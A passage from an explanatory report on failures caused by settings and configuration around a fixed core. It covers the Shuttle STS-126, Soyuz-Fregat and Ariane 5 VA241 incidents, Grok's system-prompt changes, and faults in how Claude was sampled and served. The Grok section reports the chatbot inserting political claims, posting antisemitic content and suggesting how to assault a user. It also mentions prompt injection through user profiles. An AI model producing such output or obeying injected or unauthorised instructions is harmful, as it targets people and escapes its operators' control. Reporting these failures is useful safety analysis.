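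The receiving equipment needed two words in a row, first an all-zero word that reset it and then a word containing the new setting. Both functions used the same all-zero word, and that word and the two signal processor settings were now at odd addresses. The antenna settings were still correct, but the equipment ignored them because no proper reset came first.

The consequences were mild. The crew could not finish checking conditions in the cargo module until controllers configured the signal processor with a command from the ground. For the antennas, controllers went back to the manual procedures they had used before NASA automated the switching in 1997, as Rutishauser explains in *Flight Software Office (FSO) STS-126 In-Flight Anomaly Review* (2008). This meant extra work for the rest of the flight, but NASA decided it didn't need to repair the software in orbit.

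### Nineteen years of relying on a comment

Magley traces the error to 1989, when programmers laid out this part of the compool. NASA's programming standard required them to force outgoing data onto even addresses. They arranged the data so that the commands landed on even addresses, but they didn't use the available methods for keeping them there automatically. Instead, they wrote comments in the code warning later programmers to watch the alignment.

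One warning came right after the list of past changes, where anyone adding an entry would see it. In 2000, that list ran out of space, and programmers began recording changes at the bottom of the file but left the warning where it was. By 2007, the warning was about 200 lines from where the new item went in, and the nearest affected command was 130 lines away. The reviewers and inspectors missed the problem too. Most programmers knew to avoid moving existing data, but NASA had no written rule against it, and neither the formal training nor the inspection checklist covered the risk.

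The Shuttle's standard verification then missed the fault at several levels. Detailed tests concentrated on code that had changed or that a change directly affected, so the antenna switching didn't qualify. Later tests, at Level 7, were supposed to check the general health of everything else, but they left out some functions that NASA had added many years earlier. Software generated most of the Level 8 test cases from the mission's data, and none of the Level 8 cases used the affected functions.

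One of the detailed tests came close to catching the problem. The testers wanted to see the software report a rejected command, so they expected the signal processor's setting to stay the same, and it did. But their facility had no model of the equipment that received the command, so the setting would have stayed the same whatever the software sent. Nobody looked at the software's output.

The Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory had the real equipment, and the fault appeared there three times in one series of runs. While the team was setting up a test of the switch from Ku-band to S-band, an automatic switch from S-band to Ku-band failed, so they worked around it by hand. The switch they wanted to test then failed too. They restarted from an earlier point and tried again, and it worked.

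The restart let the first switch succeed without the missing all-zero word, because the command that turned on the receiving equipment happened to contain the zeros needed for a reset. Later in the run, the switch back to Ku-band failed again. Nobody noticed, because the procedure didn't require anyone to verify that step.

The team recorded a deviation for the first failure but filed no anomaly report for any of them. This part of the test had given trouble on earlier releases for reasons unrelated to the flight software, and OI-33 contained no obvious change to the antenna switching. The one step the team formally had to verify had also passed. As with the low roll rates on the Titan's launch pad, people did not investigate a real symptom because they had a familiar explanation for it.

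The crew simulator could not have revealed the antenna fault, because its model of the equipment accepted a new setting without a reset. The other fault did appear in the simulator's data during a development run, as a rejected command to the signal processor, but no one was looking for it.

### Making the alignment harder to break

NASA patched the software for STS-119 and STS-127 and planned a permanent source-code fix for later flights. The patch put the affected commands at even addresses in a separate area of memory. An audit of releases OI-32, OI-33 and OI-34 found no other misaligned output, according to Rutishauser's *Flight Software Office (FSO) STS-126 In-Flight Anomaly Action Response* (2009).

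The longer-term changes relied less on programmers noticing a comment. The editing tool would show a warning whenever someone opened a file with unprotected output data, and a new rule required an internal board to approve any change that moved existing data in a compool. NASA also extended the Level 7 tests to every function in use and required the relevant ones to be run after any source change to this part of the software. In the avionics laboratory, staff would no longer reset equipment between runs on the same day.

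Magley recommended no change to the Level 8 tests, which was reasonable because they were meant to check the mission's data, and those data were correct. But a mission could still pass these tests and fail because a programmer had changed something else in the same block of memory. The new Level 7 requirement to test supposedly unaffected functions was therefore a more important correction than the rule about compools, which prevents only this particular mistake. The Level 7 tests can also catch side effects that nobody has thought of.

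### Soyuz-Fregat: a new launch site and an old algorithm

On November 28, 2017, a Soyuz-2.1b rocket launched from Vostochny, Russia's new spaceport in the Far East, with the Meteor-M 2-1 weather satellite and 18 smaller satellites, and all 19 fell into the Atlantic. It was the second launch from Vostochny and the first there with a Fregat, an upper stage that had flown more than 60 times from other sites.

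Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, published its investigating commission's findings two weeks later. According to Glavkosmos' *ROSCOSMOS. SOYUZ-2.1b FAILURE INVESTIGATION COMMISSION OUTPUTS* (2017), the Soyuz worked normally and delivered the Fregat to the right point. The Fregat then started turning for its first engine burn, but its orientation was wrong, and it left its planned path when the engine fired.

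The commission blamed a hidden problem in an algorithm that had worked on every earlier Soyuz-Fregat launch. No earlier launch had combined this launch pad orientation with these headings for the rocket and upper stage. The commission said the same rocket with the same payload might have succeeded from Vostochny in summer, or if planners had chosen different drop zones for the spent stages.

Alexander Ivanov, the agency's first deputy head, said in Interfax's *Nov 28 accident after launch from Vostochny* that the control system had wrongly determined the Fregat's orientation after it separated from the rocket. The problem involved an angle of 180 degrees, which could arise only at Vostochny and only on launches to sun-synchronous orbits, the near-polar orbits that many weather satellites use.

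Tech in Japan's *Finally we deal with degrees*, a rough translation from Russian, gives the actual angles, which the commission's announcement omits. The reconstruction is unofficial, but its figures fit the official findings well. The Soyuz and the Fregat had separate guidance systems whose reference directions differed by 10 degrees. On the pad, the rocket's reference plane pointed to 168.8 degrees, measured clockwise from north. The Soyuz had to turn this plane to 354 degrees, and the Fregat later had to reach 344. Before launch, each system calculated the shorter way around.

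| Guidance system | Target direction | Counterclockwise turn | Clockwise turn | Shorter way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz | 354° | 174.8° | 185.2° | Counterclockwise |
| Fregat | 344° | 184.8° | 175.2° | Clockwise |

The Soyuz rolled counterclockwise, carrying the Fregat with it. When the two separated, the Fregat was at about 354 degrees and needed to turn only another 10 degrees counterclockwise. But in this reconstruction its software never recalculated the direction and still commanded a clockwise turn, which by then meant turning about 350 degrees.

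At the Fregat's top turning speed of about one degree per second, the short turn would have taken 10 seconds and the long one almost six minutes. The Fregat had only a minute, because the Soyuz had released it just short of orbital speed and it had to fire its engine before it fell back to Earth. The engine ignited when the Fregat had turned about 55 degrees and was pointing in the wrong direction.

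The figures also explain the commission's remark about summer and other drop zones. The two systems turned in different directions because the direction exactly opposite the pad's reference, 348.8 degrees, lay between their targets of 344 and 354. If both targets had been a little over five degrees higher or lower, they would have been on the same side of that direction, and both systems would have turned the same way. Ivanov listed weather and drop zones among the conditions that created the problem, presumably because they affected the heading.

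Before the commission reported, Anatoly Zak described the mechanism somewhat differently in RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz fails to deliver 19 satellites from Vostochny*. He wrote that the Fregat's gyroscope platform reached its zero position by turning forward to 360 degrees. This is physically the same as zero, but the software treated it as a full turn away from the target and tried to correct it. Spaceflight101's *Previously Undetected Software Bug Potential Cause for Soyuz/Fregat Failure* adds that some of the gyroscopes hit a mechanical stop after 60 degrees, so the stage could no longer determine its orientation.

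The reconstructions disagree about exactly which step failed, but in all of them the Soyuz needed to turn just under 180 degrees and the Fregat just over, and the Fregat then began a long, unnecessary turn. Zak reports that the required roll at the other launch sites was normally no more than 140 degrees in either direction. More than 60 successful flights were therefore good evidence of how the algorithm behaved at those angles, but not near 180 degrees.

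### Could a test have found the Fregat error?

Ivanov said existing mathematical methods of simulating the flight could not detect the error, and the agency's head, Igor Komarov, called the stage's behavior impossible to predict. Ground tests of this mission's trajectory had passed, but that shows only that Roscosmos's established tests could not reproduce the problem. If the reconstruction is right, a simulation that ran both guidance systems together, with the real pad angle and headings, should have produced the long turn within a minute of separation.

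This would have been full as-flown testing, because the error depended on how the rocket's roll affected the upper stage. A test of the Fregat alone could start with the stage already near the correct orientation and miss the error. The commission's recommendations also support such testing. Roscosmos ordered corrections to the algorithm and the regulations, and new comprehensive procedures for simulating flights.

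Poor coordination probably contributed too. Different companies built the Soyuz and the Fregat, and Zak cites experts who thought better coordination between their guidance engineers could have exposed the problem. One contributor to a Russian spaceflight forum said the companies had exchanged a great deal of paperwork before launch, but not one memo pointing out that the pad at Vostochny faced a different way. That account is anonymous, but Roscosmos itself later conceded that the organizations involved had not coordinated their work properly.

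### The claim that the rocket was programmed for Baikonur

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin, who oversaw the space industry, gave a simpler account that became better known. On December 27, he said on television that the rocket had been programmed "as if it was taking off from Baikonur," the older spaceport in Kazakhstan. Spaceflight Now's *Russian official blames Nov. 28 launch failure on botched software programming* also quotes him as saying, "They didn't get the coordinates right."

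Roscosmos rejected this. A spokesperson said the flight mission had been designed specially for Vostochny, according to McCall's *Russia's Deputy PM Blames Simple Human Error For Failed Rocket Launch* (2017). But the agency admitted that officials had paid too little attention to possible guidance problems when launching a Fregat from the new site, and it reprimanded several of them. Rogozin replied on Facebook that Roscosmos was trying to blame "circumstances" instead of management, according to Isachenkov's *Failed space launches haunt Russia; Kremlin eyes probe (Update)* (2017).

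Both sides had reasons to favor their own version. Rogozin accused Roscosmos of systematic mismanagement, while Roscosmos stood to benefit if nobody could have foreseen the error. The technical evidence supports Roscosmos on the main point. If engineers had loaded coordinates for Baikonur, those coordinates would have been just as wrong in summer, and changing the drop zones would not have corrected them.

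Rogozin's version may be a garbled account of the same fault, since the algorithm relied on a condition that held at Baikonur and the other older sites. But comparing the flight data with the coordinates of Vostochny would have caught the error he described and missed the actual fault, because the data were correct and the algorithm could not handle them.

### Ariane 5 VA241: the usual angle on an unusual mission

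Europe's Ariane 5 had completed 82 successful missions in a row when flight VA241 lifted off from French Guiana on January 25, 2018, carrying the communications satellites SES-14 and Al Yah 3. The rocket flew 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds of flight.

The launch company, Arianespace, asked the European Space Agency (ESA) to set up an independent inquiry, which found the cause within a month (Arianespace, 2018). Before launch, engineers have to align the rocket's two inertial units, which track its motion, with a reference azimuth, a direction given as an angle clockwise from north. Missions to the transfer orbit for geostationary satellites usually need an azimuth of 90 degrees, or due east. VA241 needed 70 degrees, but its specifications contained the usual 90.

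The rocket steered relative to that reference. Spaceflight101's *Figuring out the Ariane 5 VA241 Anomaly* gives the planned heading as about 92 degrees, which is 22 degrees to the right of a reference at 70. With the reference at 90, the same 22 degrees gave a heading of 112. Spaceflight101 estimated the actual heading at 112.4 degrees, give or take 0.6, from photographs of the rocket passing in front of the Moon.

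| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment azimuth | 70° | 90° |
| Heading after launch (estimated) | about 92° | about 112° |
| Tilt of the orbit to the equator | 3° | 20.6° |
| Lowest altitude | 249 km | 232 km |
| Highest altitude | 45,234 km | about 43,200 km |

The altitudes were nearly right because the engines and the flight program worked properly. The tilt was wrong because the rocket flew on the wrong heading, and a rocket launched near the equator enters an orbit tilted by roughly the angle between its heading and due east.

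Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) gives a reason for the special value. The rocket had to release Al Yah 3 at a right angle to its direction of motion, and with the normal alignment, that maneuver would have taken one of the gyroscopes past its null position. Engineers had a good reason to change the normal alignment for a maneuver at the end of the flight, but the rocket used that setting from liftoff.

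### How the wrong azimuth escaped notice

Arianespace says only that its standard quality checks did not detect the error. According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), engineers test each mission on a "Functional Simulator" before launch, but the test does not verify a few parameters because of their nature. ESA doesn't list them, though the context strongly suggests that the alignment azimuth was one. A simulation can start with correctly aligned units, in which case the real setting never affects the result.

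A range check would not have caught the error, because 90 degrees was the most common value. A comparison with earlier missions' settings would have passed the wrong value and flagged the right one. A useful check would have compared the azimuth in the alignment procedure with the azimuth this mission's flight program required.

The rocket's own data gave no warning either, because both inertial units had the same wrong reference. Their readings agreed, and the onboard navigation indicated a normal flight. Radar did show the deviation, but about eight minutes after launch the marker on the control room's world map jumped from the actual path back to the planned one. According to Spaceflight101, the display had probably switched from radar to the rocket's own navigation data as the radars lost track.

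Contact with the rocket ended 9 minutes and 26 seconds after liftoff. The tracking stations farther along the route didn't pick it up because their antennas were aimed at the planned path, according to Spaceflight Now's *Investigators say erroneous navigation input led Ariane 5 rocket off course* (2018). The operators didn't know their satellites had survived until they received signals from them later that night.

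French newspapers reported that the companies had dropped a second check of the flight program to save money. Bastien Lachaud, an opposition member of parliament, repeated the claim in *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane* (2018), the record of an exchange in the National Assembly. He also objected to the phrase "human error", for much the same reasons as Leveson. The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, answered that the procedures were the same as for previous launches, and the companies had also denied any change. Arianespace's summary of the inquiry doesn't mention a dropped check. If the procedures hadn't changed, they had probably never been able to catch this error reliably, and earlier missions had rarely tested them.

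### Two satellites in the wrong orbit

Both satellites reached their intended orbits under their own power. SES-14, which had efficient plasma thrusters, took about four months longer than the planned five, and its operator still expected it to last its full 15 years. Al Yah 3, which relied partly on a conventional engine, lost up to half of its intended working life, according to ESA's *Ariane 5 VA241* (2023). That page gives an upper-stage problem as the cause, but the inquiry found that the launcher had worked perfectly.

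The error also brought the rocket close to the town of Kourou. Vidal told parliament that the rocket had not flown over the town and had never endangered anyone, since it was working normally. Spaceflight101 estimated that the ground track came no closer than 1.1 kilometers. But a malfunction there would have been more dangerous than on the planned route, so the local concern that Seradata describes was understandable.

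The inquiry recommended better procedures for writing, checking and approving the documents that specify the alignment, along with more consistency checks. ESA reports that the companies' action plan also covered end-to-end verification of mission-specific values, particularly the few that the simulator test leaves out. Correcting the azimuth procedure alone would have left those other values unverified. Arianespace planned to return the Ariane 5 to flight in March 2018, two months after the failure.

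### Three patterns of failure

On STS-126, the programmers who added one data item had no reason to think about antenna commands, but the two shared a block of memory, so changing one could affect the other. Checking the commands' values would not have revealed the problem. Finding it required testing functions that the change wasn't supposed to affect.

On the Soyuz-Fregat flight, an algorithm that had long worked with other angles failed with a new pad angle and headings, even though these values were correct. Finding the fault required testing both guidance systems with the new angles.

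VA241 flew a non-routine mission with the routine value of 90 degrees. That value was plausible and had not been mistyped, and the software worked properly with it on most flights. An engineer could have recognized it as wrong only by knowing what was different about this flight.

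## Grok's system prompt changes in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI attributed three public failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 to text or code around the model, not to the model's weights. It said people had changed the system prompt without approval in February and May, and that a software update in July had brought back old instructions by mistake.

On X, the social network that Musk also owns, anyone can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply, so many people see Grok's mistakes quickly. The causes were harder to check, because outsiders couldn't inspect the running system and xAI had an interest in attributing the mistakes to something other than its model.

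### A line that users found in February

A few days after xAI released Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI didn't stop Grok from revealing its prompt.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved. He said xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, but he didn't say how long it had been in use.

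Babuschkin also said that the system was "working as it should", which is too generous because the open prompt let users find the line only after it had started to affect answers. The employee's previous job doesn't explain why one person could change the instructions for a public product alone. Babuschkin doesn't announce any new review step in the remarks that Nolan quotes.

### "White genocide" in May

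On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* repeats examples from Wired, including questions about the HBO Max streaming service's new name, Medicaid cuts and a baseball player's salary. Replies often started on topic and then veered off it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the behavior.

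Users noticed the fault first. It lasted several hours, and many of the replies were then deleted. After ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, xAI said in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

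xAI promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI's statement didn't name the person, quote the line or explain how anyone could bypass the review. Grok produced replies that blamed a "rogue employee" and included the supposed text of the change, but chatbots can invent such details, so these replies are not good evidence. Many people suspected Musk, who often shares similar claims about South Africa. Nothing xAI disclosed confirms this or rules it out.

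### Why a line about South Africa changed answers about baseball

A model doesn't retain its instructions between requests, so the operator's software has to send the system prompt every time, along with the user's question and, on X, other posts from the conversation. The model calculates the probabilities for its next word from all of this text. A sentence about South Africa in the system prompt is therefore part of the input even when someone asks about a baseball player's salary.

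In ordinary software, a programmer who wanted a special answer on one topic would write a condition so that the program gave it only for that topic. With a system prompt, the model has to infer from the wording when an instruction applies, and it can wrongly apply the instruction to other topics. The Centaur's roll filter constant had a similarly broad effect, because the filter used it on every measurement.

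Side effects like this can be hard to find in testing. Suppose a new line makes a bot bring up the line's topic in 5 percent of its replies to unrelated questions. Someone who tries 20 unrelated questions has a 36 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the bot answers 100,000 such questions a day, it would bring up the topic about 5,000 times. The tester might not try unrelated questions at all, since the obvious way to test a line about South Africa is to ask about South Africa.

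Before xAI's statement, two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that a prompt edit was the likely cause. They said it was how someone would change a chatbot's output very quickly if they didn't care about the effects on everything else.

### Old instructions return in July

Grok's prompt changed twice within a few days in early July. According to PolitiFact, xAI updated its published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. By July 8, Fortune (2025) was reporting users' complaints that Grok had moved to the right.

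xAI said the second change was accidental, in a statement reproduced by *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page. According to the statement, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares the text before the model receives it. The update added eleven lines of deprecated instructions (ones retired but not necessarily deleted).

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. Members of Congress wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI switched off the bot on X at around 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

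The company says it noticed the replies "on the morning of July 8" and immediately began to investigate. Even if it noticed just before noon, it left the bot running for more than three more hours. In its statement, the company mentions technical staff who monitor Grok, but not the round-the-clock team it promised in May, so it isn't clear whether that team didn't exist, missed the problem or lacked the authority to turn the bot off.

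xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system and running it again to see what changed. They blamed three of the eleven lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to continue whatever hate speech was already in a thread.

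Two of the three lines came from a list headed "Formatting". A reviewer could easily have approved them as matters of style, and they would probably have done no harm in a friendly thread. As with the smoothing program described earlier, someone had to run the model with these lines and hostile posts as input to find the problem, because reading the instructions wasn't enough.

xAI says it does run such tests. Before it connects a new version of the model to the bot, it tests the model by itself and then the whole system, including the bot's special prompt, against the kinds of users found on X. But the statement doesn't say whether anyone ran these tests on the July 7 update. If they did, they may have used a prompt without the eleven lines, much as the Titan's test laboratory used filter constants that weren't on the load tape. Or the lines may have been present and the tests missed the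 effect.

xAI deleted the added instructions, reworked the system and simulated the threads that had set off the worst replies. It also said it had added monitoring tools and new steps before release. This was a better response than in February or May, because it included a test of the assembled system on the inputs known to cause trouble.

### The published prompts were not the ones in use

After May, anyone could read Grok's prompts on GitHub. When the July posts appeared, the programmer Simon Willison guessed that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness had caused them. xAI then blamed different lines, including one about offending politically correct people. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was not in the published history. The public could not have reviewed it, and outsiders who relied on the published file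 were misled about the cause.

Willison blamed the company's manual process for updating the repository and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. That would fix outdated copies, but it might not have revealed the July fault. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, the repository contains templates, which are files with blanks and conditions that other software fills in. In July, that software seems to have added the bad text, so even an up-to-date template could have omitted it. To know what Grok received, someone would need to record the complete text sent to the model, which would be harder to publish because it also contains users' posts.

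The published prompts were still useful for studying the changes xAI made openly. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports, for example, that Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but named the left when given the July 6 prompt.

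FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting that, by July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left. At most about six of the 41 answers were therefore unchanged. The leftward changes were mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If Musk wanted a general shift to the right, short instructions were a powerful but imprecise way to get it.

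The experiment is the best independent evidence here that prompt edits alone can change Grok's answers on many subjects. It doesn't test xAI's account of the July 8 posts, and the prompts it used may not have matched everything the bot on X received.

### Was the model part of the problem?

In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that the July posts were "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the fault was confined to the bot's integration with X and did not involve any change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

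The members of Congress had anticipated this defense and asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt, because a small prompt change couldn't push other models into racism and Nazism. Even if the prompt did set off the behavior, he argued, that would indicate a looser approach to safety at xAI than at other companies.

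Both sides can be right. xAI says that the weights (c in y = F(c, d, x)) stayed the same and the instructions (d) changed, so the change in d explains why the posts began on July 7 and 8. But how badly a model behaves under those instructions also depends on c, which could be flawed even if it didn't change. Bicking's claim about other models is unproven, though researchers could test it by giving several models the same eleven lines and threads and comparing the replies.

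Two details make xAI's explanation look incomplete. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting from users, which is hard to explain if it was only reflecting the tone of a thread. Musk also said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a weakness of the model than a coding accident, although the added lines could have made Grok more compliant.

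xAI also treated the published lines as a possible risk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* notes that the company removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, although it later blamed other text. The removal may have been a precaution while engineers were still looking for the cause. But the prompt for Grok 4, released the same week, contained a similar permission.

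### What mandatory review could have stopped

The strongest promise made in May was to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It applies to only some of the prompt changes made in 2025.

| Change | Was it approved? | Would a block on unreviewed prompt edits have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| February: ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump | No | Yes |
| May: specific response on a political topic | No | Yes, if nobody could bypass it |
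| Early July: media bias and political incorrectness | Apparently yes | No |
| July 7: eleven retired lines | Unclear | Probably not |

Controlling access is the right remedy for the February and May changes. In July, a code update brought back text already in the system, and as far as xAI has disclosed, nobody edited the prompt without permission. A second engineer might have reviewed the update carefully and still approved it, because the changed code may not have contained the old instructions. The fault on Shuttle mission STS-126 was similar, since a change in one part of the software altered the data that another part sent out.

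xAI's own descriptions leave some doubt about what went wrong. Its July statement describes an update that had an unintended effect, while Lim's letter calls it an "unintended update". If engineers meant to release the update, the company needed a better test of the result. If they released it by accident, the company also needed better control over releases.

The eleven lines had no purpose by July 2025, like the Centaur's roll filter in 1999. Deleting the lines when xAI retired them would have prevented this failure with less work than any test.

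In their July letter, members of Congress asked which checks xAI had put in place after May. They wrote that the company had also blamed the unauthorized change for a reply in which Grok expressed skepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. Lim's August letter was a reply to a different group of lawmakers. As Jewish Insider reports it, the letter lists the July repairs and refers to "rigorous processes" but doesn't describe the checks promised in May.

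### Later prompt fixes and failures

xAI kept changing the prompt after the bot returned. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a 2026 paper on what users think of system prompts, documents several edits within one week of July. On July 15, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Willison reports that xAI made that edit because Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said when someone asked for its opinion. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral joke about "MechaHitler". xAI added another line telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The July posts had become part of what Grok found in its searches, so removing the faulty instructions hadn't removed all their effects.

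The company now operates as SpaceXAI and uses the name SpaceXSI. Its prompt repository was still public in May 2026. In July 2026, according to Willison (2026), it also released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the main prompts, after users discovered that the tool could upload entire folders of their files. The surrounding code is more informative than a template because readers can see how the program assembles the prompt. But the company released the code in one batch, without its change history, and Grok Build is separate from the bot on X.

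X investigated racist and offensive posts by Grok in March 2026, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). In August, Grok repeated inflammatory text from user profiles, including false accusations against Musk and a call for his assassination. Grok blamed prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will treat it as an instruction, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

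In December 2024, Willison described a weakness of this kind that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found. Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, which put words chosen by users inside the operator's instructions. xAI closed Rehberger's reports as "Informational". It isn't clear whether the August 2026 failure happened the same way, but requiring employees to get approval for prompt changes would not stop users from changing the prompt by editing their profiles.

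In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the attorneys general allege the company built the feature on purpose, which is a different charge from failing to catch a bad instruction.

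## Sampling and serving settings around unchanged model weights

A chatbot's answers can change even when nobody edits its weights or system prompt. The weights only produce a score for each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. Other software uses those scores to choose a token, and its settings and faults can also affect the answers.

### From scores to words

A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If word i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

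pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the denominator adds up the same term for every candidate word, so the probabilities total 1. Suppose only three words are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word | Words kept with top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2 |
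| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 3 |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores. At 0.1 the scores become 20, 10 and 0, and the exponential turns the gaps into enormous differences in probability. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead always takes the highest-scoring word, which engineers call greedy decoding.

The software can also discard unlikely words before it draws one at random. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely words, while top-p keeps just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a set total. The software then rescales the probabilities of the remaining words. With top-k at 2 and a temperature of 1, the first word's probability rises to 0.731 and the second's to 0.269. The last column of the table assumes that the software applies the temperature first, as is common. The same top-p value then keeps one, two or three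 words depending on the temperature, so judging either setting requires knowing the other.

An operator who typed a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1.0 would make a factor-of-ten error like the one in the Titan's filter constant. According to *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 accept temperatures from 0 to 2, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepts temperatures from 0 to 1. A range check would therefore reject 10 but accept 0.1 for all three models.

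The replies would still be fluent, and the clearest symptom would probably be repetition. If every word of a 100-word reply had the odds in the table, the chance of getting the most likely word every time would be 99.5 percent at a temperature of 0.1 and practically zero at 1. The mistake could do more harm on some models. *HalluHard* (2026), a paper on invented facts in long conversations, quotes a warning that Google's Gemini 3 may loop or perform worse below a temperature of 1.0, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning.

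Some developers prevent the error by not letting users change the setting. When researchers ran the experiments in *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), the interfaces for Claude's and OpenAI's reasoning models allowed only a temperature of 1.0.

Software can also drop a correctly entered value before it reaches the model. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, found that its code treated a temperature of 0 for Claude as if the user had left the setting blank. The code gave no warning, and the model ran at a default near 1.0. The configuration file would still have shown the intended number, so a user would have had to check the request the software sent to catch the fault.

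### Three faults in serving Claude

In 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison reproduced, that every server loaded the same unchanging model file, ran the same software and used the same temperature. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote. He may have been right about Claude 3, but his argument depends on the serving software staying the same as much as on the model file staying the same.

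By August 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each of which needed its own optimizations. Three faults in the serving systems then overlapped, as the company described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4, with the rollout complete by September 18 |
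| Wrong characters appeared in the output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| The most likely word could disappear | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 to 12 |

The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of those requests, as InfoQ (2025) also reports.

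About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so their later messages tended to go to the same server. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004 percent. Two people could therefore request the same model on the same day and reasonably disagree about whether it had become worse.

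The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some generated code had syntax errors.

### How the most likely word disappeared

The third fault was in the step that picks the most likely words. The model calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processors are designed for 32-bit ones. Google's compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the calculation could then give different results for which word was most likely, and sometimes the selection step left that word out altogether.

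If the first word in the three-word example were lost, the second word's chance would rise from about 24 percent to 73 percent at a temperature of 1, and the software would choose it every time at a temperature of 0. No permitted temperature or top-p setting could have caused either result on its own, because both settings always leave the most likely word available.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that words occasionally went missing at temperature 0 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate form of top-k that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely words. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it returned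 completely wrong results.

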